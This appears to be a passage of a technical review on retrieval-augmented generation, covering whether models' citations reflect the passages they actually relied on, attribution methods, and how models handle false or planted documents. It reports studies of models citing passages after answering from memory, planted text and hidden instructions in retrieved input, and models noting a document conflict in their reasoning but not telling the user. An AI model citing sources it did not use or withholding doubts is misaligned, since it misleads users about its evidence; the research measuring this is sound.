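The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell which difference matters. A model's rate varies between datasets. Three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning had broadly similar rates.

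On Natural Questions, the two studies found 57% and 14% for uncited passages. The control can't explain the gap, because it is 0 for this placement. The choice of cases explains at most part of it. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those whose planted phrase did not reappear in the new answer, because the phrase came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when they planted nothing. Even if they had kept only 60% of the 371 claims, including all 52 with moved citations, the rate would have been 23%.

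The citation format probably matters more. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it can cite the altered passage and keep its original citation. Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. The models also differ greatly in size and training, and Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in passages that Command R+ had itself judged relevant. Neither study varied these factors separately. For random passages, where the altered text has little to do with the question, the two rates on Natural Questions are close, at 12% and 10.8%.

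### Obedience or post-rationalization?

In the Batman example from the first section, the model originally answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited Ledger's biography. The four words "Heath Ledger plays the" caused the model to instead cite the cartoon's plot summary, which mentions the Joker. The answer stayed the same, and the biography was still in the input.

The model may only have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the plot summary now contained the words. Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of moved citations by hand to find out how often that happens, but they have not done this.

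Obedience is a poor explanation of the Ledger case because the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role and doesn't mention the film, while the biography contains the whole statement. Obedience explains the bridge case better. If someone appends "bridge opened in 1932" to a passage that names the bridge but gives no date, the passage arguably now supports the claim, and citing it is not an error.

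Someone checking by hand should therefore see whether the altered passage supports the claim. If it does not, the citation is bad whatever caused it. If it does, reading can't show whether the model relied on it, because the date could have come from either passage. The checker could settle some of these cases with a second edit, leaving "1932" in the altered passage and changing the engineering record to 1941. If the model then writes 1941 and cites the altered passage, it took the date from the engineering record and cited the wrong document.

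The planting test detects when a citation follows wording, but even a clear misattribution would not show that the model answered from memory. Qwen may have used Ledger's biography both times and changed only the citation.

Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. For a question about Uganda's capital, copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effect.

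This is consistent with a shortcut in which the model cites a document because the document mentions the same thing as the question. But the researchers studied only one model, in a single-document setting. They also did not trace how the model produced its answer, so they could not test how much that process overlaps with the one that produces the citation.

### Removing a passage

The most direct test of whether a model needed a passage is to take it away. *Leave-one-out* deletes each passage in turn and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. For an answer $R$ to question $Q$ with passages $C$, the score of passage $j$ is

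$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } j, Q)$$

A high score means that the answer became much less likely without the passage.

Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's probabilities, but they can check whether its answer changes when part of the context is removed or masked. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*. They split the context into three parts and looked for one that was enough for the model to answer correctly. Within that part, they masked a fifth of the words at a time to find words that the model needed. They found both a sufficient part and needed words for 100 of the 224 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly with the full context, and for 149 of the 227 that GPT-4o had.

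The experiment used only the 311 of 790 questions that GPT-4o failed without the context, to keep answers recalled from memory out of the results. This makes a changed answer easier to interpret, but it excludes the questions that GPT-4o could have answered from memory, the ones where post-rationalization is a concern.

Removal tests are also less reliable when several passages state the same fact. Suppose the system retrieves a fourth passage about the bridge, an old newspaper report that also gives 1932. The probabilities below are invented.

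| Removed | Probability of "1932" if the model does not know the date | Score | Probability of "1932" if it does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.95 | | 0.95 | |
| Engineering record | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Newspaper report | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.56 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Suppose two retrieved passages both state a date that the model does not know. The model needs at least one of them, but leave-one-out gives each a score near zero because the other still supplies the date. Both passages therefore appear unused, and the dependence shows only when both are removed together.

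In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that appear more than once in long documents with charts and tables. They covered either the place that a benchmark lists as the evidence or every copy they had found. Across four models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the listed place. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct in that test but became wrong when they covered every copy. For those answers, covering a single place would not have shown that the answer depended on the document.

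The experiment used only 25 to 32 correct answers per model and selected for repeated facts, so the percentages do not describe ordinary questions. But repeated facts are common. In one benchmark, an exact copy of a needed fact appeared outside the listed evidence for about a fifth of all questions and about half of those about financial reports.

Covering every copy solves part of the problem, if someone can find them all. Covering the copies found by an automatic search achieved 78% of the additional effect of covering those found by annotators. But covering every copy still can't show whether the model read the engineering record or the newspaper. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks can reveal which of two places the model used if both state the same fact.

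### Estimating influence with attribution scores

Testing every combination of passages is impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each passage. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, tries a random sample instead:

1. Split the input into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sources and compute the probability of the original response. Repeat this with new selections, at least 32 times in their experiments.
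3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sources are present. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources.
4. Use each source's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effect of further deletions, and ContextCite generally matched or beat simpler methods. One of these added up the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention is an unreliable guide to influence.

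ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the input as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases where they had changed the response. Those cases are relatively easy, because the response would have been very unlikely without the hidden text. The bridge example is harder because two passages give the same date. Suppose the model writes 1932 whenever its input includes at least one of them. It then writes 1932 in every trial that includes the engineering record, and in half of the trials that leave the record out, because half of those include the newspaper. The record's estimated effect is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the newspaper's is the same. A sole source would get 1. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their repeated facts, the listed passage received about a third of the score it would have received without copies.

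Shapley values, a method from game theory, also divide the credit, by averaging a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case in which three AI agents supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, because the other two still supply the answer, while Shapley values give each a third of the points. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents RISE, which credits a passage only with what the rest of the input cannot supply. Two exact copies should therefore each get little credit. None of these scores identifies which copy the model read.

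Estimating the leave-one-out scores with fewer model calls doesn't remove this ambiguity either. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate all the scores at once, but an accurate approximation would reproduce the near-zero scores in the table.

Other methods use the model's internal computations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which has two steps. It first compares the model's prediction for each word of the answer with and without the passages, and keeps the words whose prediction shifts most. For each of those words, it then finds the most influential passage tokens using gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input. MIRAGE cites the passages that contain those tokens. *Attributing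 Response to Context* (2025) also compares the model's predictions under different inputs but does not need gradients.

MIRAGE agreed with human labels in 79% to 87% of cases on average, depending on its settings. But the labels recorded whether a document supported the answer, because people can't see which document a model used. The agreement therefore shows that MIRAGE finds plausible citations, but is much weaker evidence that these are the passages the model relied on.

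### When the model already knows the answer

In the bridge table, removing both passages barely changes the output of the model that has memorized the date. A score near zero can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model has already memorized its contents.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned three models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after. Each question came with three extracts from the training documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings of the extracts before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also adapted the methods to guess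 which extracts came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

If a model has learned a fact and relies less on the extract, a test of reliance should give the extract a lower score. Trinh and colleagues are therefore too harsh in treating the changed rankings as a failure on the grounds that an extract that supports the answer still does so after training. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways. The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect post-rationalization, but it is also indirect, because a model may not have answered from memory even if the extract was in its training data.

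### Replacing the fact

In the newest test, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026, *Cited but Unused*) take a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. For the bridge, every 1932 might become 1957. The model used the passages if it now answers 1957, and its memory if it still answers 1932. Changing every copy avoids the problem of repeated facts, but the test doesn't show which copy the model used.

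Each model was tested on 800 factual questions. The share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages exclude cases where the model gave neither the value from memory nor the one in the passage. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages.

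These rates are lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different failures. The planting test counts citations that move to a passage with matching words, while the replacement test counts answers that do not follow the passages.

The replacement has to be thorough. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its body. A model that took 2016 from the title then appeared to have answered from memory. After they also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the original value, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

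The result also depends on how far the new date is from the true one:

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B answers from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If an edited passage contains an implausible date, a model may reject it and answer from its training instead, which is often sensible. The test would count this as an answer from memory, even if the model had used the original passage. The smallest change to the date therefore gives the best estimate of how often the model relies on the passage, though the same error can still occur.

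In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model repeated the false value from the edited passage but also gave the true one and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Stronger models may well detect the edits more often, which would make the decision to count such answers matter more.

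Abbas and colleagues also tested whether checks that need less compute could identify the claims that came from memory. They report AUROC, the chance that a check ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best check compares the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages.

| Check | AUROC |
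| --- | --- |
| Support, main entailment model | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| ContextCite (one model only) | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Change in prediction at the disputed number | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The failure of the support check mainly shows that these entailment models miss changed dates. The edit had removed the true value from every passage, so an answer from memory contradicted whatever passage the model cited, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the failure to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees with the answer, so the check passes. That explanation is sound for ordinary passages but does not fit the edited passages in this experiment.

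The best check has a different weakness: it mostly detects whether the model already knows the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. A check that treats knowledge as a sign of post-rationalization would wrongly flag many of those 191 answers. If a false alarm counts as much as a miss, none of the checks was precise enough to make the citations more honest overall by flagging claims. Some developers still use removal scores as training rewards, so these weaknesses can affect what a model learns.

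Replacing the fact is more informative than these checks, but a model can pass by repeating a false claim. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of them. This answer passes the test because the model relied on its passages.

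## Why explanations built on incorrect documents are hard to detect

When the Qwen model dated the first iPhone to 1967, the researchers knew the date was false because they had put it in the passages. Nobody has checked the documents that a deployed system retrieves for a user's question. If one of them is wrong, the model can write an explanation that looks just like one based on a correct document.

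### How a document can be wrong

A document can be wrong for a question even if every sentence in it is true. The table uses the bridge to give an example of each kind of problem.

| Problem | Example | Would a support check catch a wrong answer that cites it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off topic | A page about the ferry company that says nothing about when the bridge opened | Yes, because the page gives no date |
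| Similar name | An accurate record of another bridge with the same name | Only if the passage shows which bridge it describes |
| Outdated | A 2015 page that gives the toll, when the user wants today's toll | Only if the checker sees the page's date |
| False | The travel page that gives 1923 | No |
| Incomplete | A page that gives 1931 and omits that only construction vehicles could cross until 1932 | No |

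Ordinary web searches return incorrect documents. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, though in some pairs neither page contained a false statement. For "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", one page described Old World coral snakes, which live there, and the other described an American species. For a question about whether Florida panthers are close to extinction, the answer depended on when the page was written. People also plant false text deliberately so that systems will retrieve it, and a check of whether the document supports the explanation treats planted text the same as an honest mistake.

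### Why support and reliance checks can miss a false source

The argument has three premises:

1. A support check compares text with text, so its verdict depends on what the passages say and not on what happened.
2. A reliance check measures how the model's output changes when someone edits the passages, whether or not the original passage was true.
3. For most true passages, someone could write a false one that is equally clear and coherent, and a model could use it in the same way.

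If the false passage replaces the true one and the model's claim changes to match, both checks can still give the same results. So neither check alone can reveal that the source is wrong.

To test this on the travel page, suppose the model does not remember when the bridge opened and the retriever returns only one passage with a date.

| Check | With the engineering record | With the travel page |
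| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 1932, citing the record | 1923, citing the travel page |
| Does the cited passage support the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens if someone removes the passage? | The model stops giving 1932 | The model stops giving 1923 |
| What happens if someone changes the year to 1957? | The model writes 1957 | The model writes 1957 |

The results are the same in both columns, although only one answer is right. A stricter judge model or a more careful edit would not help, because the checks already work perfectly in this example.

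The argument shows only that the results can stay the same, and in practice something often differs. In the original example, the retriever returned both pages, so a checker that read all the passages would detect the disagreement, while a support check that reads only the cited passage would miss it. Even then, the disagreement shows only that the two pages cannot both be right about the same bridge, not which one is wrong. Each page's author and date, the model's own knowledge of the bridge, or a search for another source could help to decide. These all add evidence that the two checks leave out, but each can fail.

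### Right answers from wrong documents

Developers who have a reference answer can compare it with the model's answer and catch the 1923 error without judging the source. But a false document can also lead to a right answer, and then the comparison won't reveal the problem.

Suppose the question is whether the bridge was open by 1950. The model takes the date 1923 from the travel page and answers yes because 1923 is before 1950. The answer is correct, the page supports it, and the model relied on the page, but the date in the explanation is nine years too early. This can happen with any question that has few possible answers, because many false premises lead to the same conclusion.

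Irrelevant or incomplete passages can also accompany right answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied how often this happens. They call the context retrieved for a question *sufficient* if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in that context. The judgement covers all the passages together and does not require knowing the true answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples correctly.

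Large models of that time, including GPT-4o, answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to memory, but some remained after the researchers excluded questions that the model could answer without any passages. Some of the remaining questions were yes-or-no questions, which a model has a good chance of guessing correctly. In other cases, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model remembered the rest. For example, a question about an actress's role in a television series came with a passage that named the actresses but not their roles.

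Retrieved passages also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this fall is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions when the passages didn't contain enough information.

Sufficiency is a useful test for missing evidence, but it is of little use for detecting false evidence. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow $A'$ to be wrong, because a system has no reference answer when a real user asks a question. They also count contradictory information as insufficient. In the bridge example, the engineering record and the travel page contradict each other, so the context is insufficient unless something in it settles the date. If the retriever misses the engineering record,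 the context loses its only correct date but becomes sufficient, because nothing in it contradicts the travel page.

### When the model knows better

A model that has learned the correct date, 1932, could detect the travel page's error. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how often models reject a false document in this way. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and asked each one with and without a document. They changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10 or moving a date by up to 100 years.

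| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The second column of percentages matters because a model could reject every false document by ignoring all documents. Claude Opus rejected more false documents than GPT-4o and accepted correct ones about as often, so it was better at telling the two apart.

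Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own, and more often when they had low confidence in their own answer. When asked what year a congressman became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. It changed its answer to 1965 when a document gave that year, but still answered 1975 when the document gave 1899. Small errors are therefore the hardest for a model to catch, and probably for a reader too.

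These models are now old, but Lai and Huang (2026) tested somewhat newer ones in *FutureBench*, using news events from before and after the models' training data ended. For each of 3,629 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage that supported the true answer, one that supported a false answer and one that contained neither answer. In the basic test, Lai and Huang used a prompt to warn the model that the passage might be incorrect and tell it to give the answer it believed. The table shows how often each model gave the false passage's answer.

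| Model | Events before its training data ended | Events after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

The two sets of events differ in topic and difficulty, but the gap for GPT-5.1 is so large that knowledge of the events is the most likely explanation. The *ClashEval* figures come from different questions and prompts, so comparing them with these results would not show how much models have improved. In both experiments, a model's prior knowledge strongly affected whether it accepted a false passage.

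Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the model to check that the passage was relevant and consistent and contained enough evidence before answering from it, and to decline if the passage was insufficient or unreliable. A well-written false passage meets all these criteria. On the earlier events, the new prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also reduced GPT-5.1's rate of correct answers from true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

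Sometimes both failures occurred on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini gave the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus". But o4-mini declined to answer when the passage had the real name, "America First Caucus". Under the basic prompt, it had answered correctly with both passages.

The verification prompt also told the model to answer from the passage instead of from memory. Lai and Huang separated the effects of the two instructions on 902 of the later events. All five models gave the most false answers when told to prioritize the passage without any check. Adding the check reduced the rate of false answers, but for o4-mini only from 97.3% to 95.6%. Much of the harm on earlier events therefore probably came from telling the models to set aside knowledge that would have prevented false answers. A different prompt, which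 warned of misleading passages and put memory first, recovered at least 82% of the correct answers that each model had lost.

The later events test the argument about text checks more closely, because the models knew little about them. On these events, the verification prompt reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9%, but its accuracy with true passages fell further, from 71.6% to 56.0%. In all six models tested on these events, the loss with true passages was larger than any gain with false ones. The prompt seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer without making them better at recognizing falsehood, as one would expect if the text gave them little evidence of whether it was true.

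Each test used a single passage with no named source, so the models could not compare sources or judge their reputations. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the answers. A second model agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample, but no person checked them.

### Whether the model tells the user

A model can detect a conflict between a document and its training without telling the user. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on false documents. The test used 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, chosen because every model answered each one correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

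In a multiple-choice test that also used questions from two older datasets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. A user who sees only the final response can therefore miss a reason to doubt the document that appeared in the model's reasoning.

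Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly 100% to about 25%. The models themselves rated plausibility, so an expert might rank the documents differently. But as in *ClashEval*, the models caught the errors that a reader is most likely to catch without help.

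*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses false documents for nearly the opposite purpose. One of its tests pairs the question of why a tree branch floats on water with a fabricated article about the magnetic properties of wood. The prompt instructs the model to use only the article, and the scoring counts "Wood is magnetic" as correct. *ClashEval* would count the same behaviour as an error. The two rules suit different users, since someone summarizing a novel wants the novel's facts and someone asking about wood wants the truth. But a high score on this *FaithEval* test is evidence that a model follows its documents, and does not measure whether it can recognize a false one. When Luo and colleagues included *FaithEval* questions in their multiple-choice test, the models accepted those documents less often than any others, probably because the claims were so obviously false.

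A model cannot use knowledge from training to detect false statements about private documents or recent events. That knowledge can also be wrong. If the travel page's error was in the training data, the model's memory will match the page. If an archive corrects a date after training ends, the model's memory will still contain the old date. A system that treats every conflict with memory as a sign of error would then reject the corrected record.

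### Agreement among passages

When several passages give the same date, it seems more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on whether their authors obtained the date independently.

Suppose three web pages give 1923 and the engineering record gives 1932. Assume that each source is right 80% of the time, that no other dates are possible, and that both dates seemed equally likely beforehand. If all four sources are independent, the odds in favour of 1923 are

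$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2}{0.2^3 \times 0.8} = 16$$

or 16 to 1. If two of the web pages copied the third, they add nothing, and the odds are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 1$$

so the evidence is evenly balanced. The model sees the same four passages either way. Copied wording can sometimes give the copying away, but a page that took only the year and wrote its own sentences would look independent.

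*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset, which tests models on mixtures of valid, irrelevant and false documents. It has 500 questions, each with five or six documents on average. Some questions have several valid answers because people or things share a name. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael Jordan the professor in 1956. The researchers added irrelevant documents and documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one.

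With all the documents in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 32.6% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. A separate test used 200 questions, each with two valid answers and one document for each answer. Llama's score fell by 46% when the researchers added up to three documents that promoted a false answer.

Counting passages can mislead a model even when every document is true. Wang and colleagues took questions with two valid answers, kept one document for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. Llama's score fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model favouring the answer with more documents and omitting the other. Always choosing the majority answer would build in this mistake, discarding the professor because more people write about the basketball player.

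Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model so that the number of documents would matter less. The copies answered independently, then could revise their answers over up to three rounds after seeing a summary of the others' answers. On RAMDocs, this raised Llama's score from 32.6% to 34.4% and Qwen's from 20.6% to 26.4%. The method prevents one document from being lost among the others, but the copies can still draw only on the same passages and the same memory. If three pages repeat one error and the model can't recall the fact, more rounds of debate add no new evidence about which answer is right.

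### Source reputation and dates

In the bridge example, a person would probably trust the engineering record over the travel page. If the record is right 95% of the time and the three web pages are copies that are right 80% of the time, the odds are almost 5 to 1 in favour of 1932. A source's reputation can therefore outweigh a majority if the system knows it and gives it enough weight.

Wan and colleagues tested what makes a web page persuasive to a model. They showed each model a question with two web passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer the model gave. They repeated this with many pairs to calculate how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. They then had a language model edit the passages and measured how the edits changed that rate.

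Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a neutral tone had little effect or made it less persuasive to the models. Making it more relevant to the question helped considerably. Even an opening sentence that stated which question the passage was about made the models favor it more often. These were early models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so newer ones may respond differently.

The retriever has already selected the passages for relevance, so a generator that also favours relevance repeats the retriever's preference instead of correcting it. For example, a travel page headed "When did the bridge open?" would have an advantage at both stages over a record that gives the date in a list of construction milestones.

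Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates from the passages, so their experiment did not test whether a source's reputation influences models. Many retrieval systems split documents into chunks and may lose the same information. Developers can attach the publisher and date to each chunk, which at least helps the model distinguish a 2009 travel page from an archive record. The text of a passage is a poor substitute for this information because an official style is easy to produce. Luo and colleagues had a model write the same false claim as a social media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article.

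Reputable sources are also sometimes wrong. The archive in the earlier example had the wrong date in its own record, and until it found the error, any system that ranked sources by reputation would have preferred that date. The Wikipedia page about Bob Marley's home gave both 1986 and 1987 for the museum's opening, so trusting Wikipedia would not have settled the question. Publication dates help with tolls and animal populations, where newer figures usually replace older ones. But for the year a bridge opened, a report from that week may be better evidence than a page copied from the travel site yesterday.

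### Uncertainty across reasoning paths

A search agent might reach a different answer if it had phrased its query differently. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, turn this into a measure of confidence. Their method, R2C, first lets the agent answer normally, giving an answer $r$. It then picks a step in the agent's work, changes it and lets the agent continue from there. The change can be a paraphrased query, an instruction to treat the earlier search results as unhelpful, or a request to validate the final answer. After $B$ altered runs with answers $r^1, \dots, r^B$, the confidence is the share that match the original:

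$$C = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[r^b = r]$$

If the agent first answers 1923 and three of four altered runs also give 1923, the confidence is 0.75.

R2C separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.82 across five search systems and three datasets. It retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods, and Soudani and colleagues attribute its success partly to this variety. A new query may find the engineering record that the first one missed, and the runs will then disagree.

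But the formula measures whether the answers are stable, and a widely copied error is very stable. If every query leads to a page that took its date from the travel site, all the runs return 1923 and the confidence is 1. A correct answer can also get a low score if it appears only in one obscure record that most of the altered queries fail to find. The average AUROC doesn't show how often either case occurs, because it combines errors from false documents with errors from bad searches and misread passages.

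A more direct remedy is to check the fact in a source that could not have copied the error. For the bridge, that might be a newspaper from the week it opened. Someone has to choose that source by considering where the first one came from, because an ordinary second search ranks pages by relevance and may return another page with the same error. For a private collection, such as a client's files, there may be no second source.

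## Whether rewarding right answers is enough

Testing support, reliance and source correctness takes extra work, and none of the tests is fully reliable. Training may not need them. A model that uses the right documents should answer more questions correctly than one that ignores them, so rewarding right answers should also teach the model to use them. Developers would then need only questions with known answers, without labeled passages or a judge model whose mistakes training could reinforce.

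There is good evidence that reading documents helps models answer correctly. It is doubtful that rewarding correct answers will therefore lead models to read the documents, because a model can also answer correctly from memory or by guessing.

### Credit in the original RAG model

The original RAG system already relied on this argument. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a retriever to BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, and trained them together on pairs of questions and answers. No labels showed which document to retrieve. In one version, the generator considers each retrieved document separately, and the system adds up the results:

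$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ one of the top retrieved documents. The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to the document, and the second is the probability that the generator produces the answer given that document. Training minimizes $-\log p(y|x)$ for the reference answer.

Each document's share of the credit is its term divided by the total:

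$$p(z|x,y) = \frac{p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)}{p(y|x)}$$

Training raises the retriever's score for the document if this share is larger than the document's retrieval probability, and lowers the score if the share is smaller. The share also determines how much the generator learns from that document.

The table applies this to the bridge, with invented probabilities. The model has memorized the date weakly in the first case and strongly in the second.

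| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of "1932", weak memory | Share of credit | Probability of "1932", strong memory | Share of credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, engineering record | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 2, no date | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 3, travel page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With weak memory, training works as it should under the hopeful argument. The total is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.54, and passage 1 supplies 0.45 of it. Its share therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the retriever learns to rank it higher even though nobody labelled it.

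With strong memory, the total is 0.66, and passage 2's share rises from 0.2 to 0.27. The retriever learns to favour a passage that contains no evidence, because the model can still write "1932" after reading it. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) describes this kind of training as giving more weight to passages that contribute to the correct output, but it actually favours any passage after which the model is more likely than average to produce that output, whether or not the passage contributed to it.

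If the model ignored the passages and wrote "1932" with probability 0.9 after each one, each passage's share would equal its retrieval probability and the retriever would learn nothing. Lewis and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments on tasks such as story generation. The retriever began to return the same documents for every input, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. They suggest that such tasks may depend less on facts, or that long outputs may give the retriever a weaker training signal.

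Memory also affected which documents got credit within a sentence. In a second version of the system, each word could draw on a different document. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a document that named *The Sun Also Rises* got most of the credit at the start of the title, but the credit then spread across the documents. BART could complete the title from "The Sun" alone, so the remaining words no longer depended on any document.

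On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers from documents. This ability improves accuracy, but it also shows that the loss can reward answers that no retrieved document states.

### Training a search agent on outcomes

Search-R1, the search agent from the first section, applies the same idea with reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each search returned three passages, and the agent could take up to four actions. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The prompt allowed any number of searches, including none, and searching itself earned no reward.

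The agent learned to search anyway, and it searched more often as training went on. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B's base model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets. The same model reached 27.6% when Jin and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning but without a search engine.

One Search-R1 example shows how search can improve results by letting the model earn rewards it would miss if it relied on memory. The question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a fragrance called Curious. The model without search assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance, found that Britney Spears had launched it, searched for her birthplace and correctly answered McComb, Mississippi.

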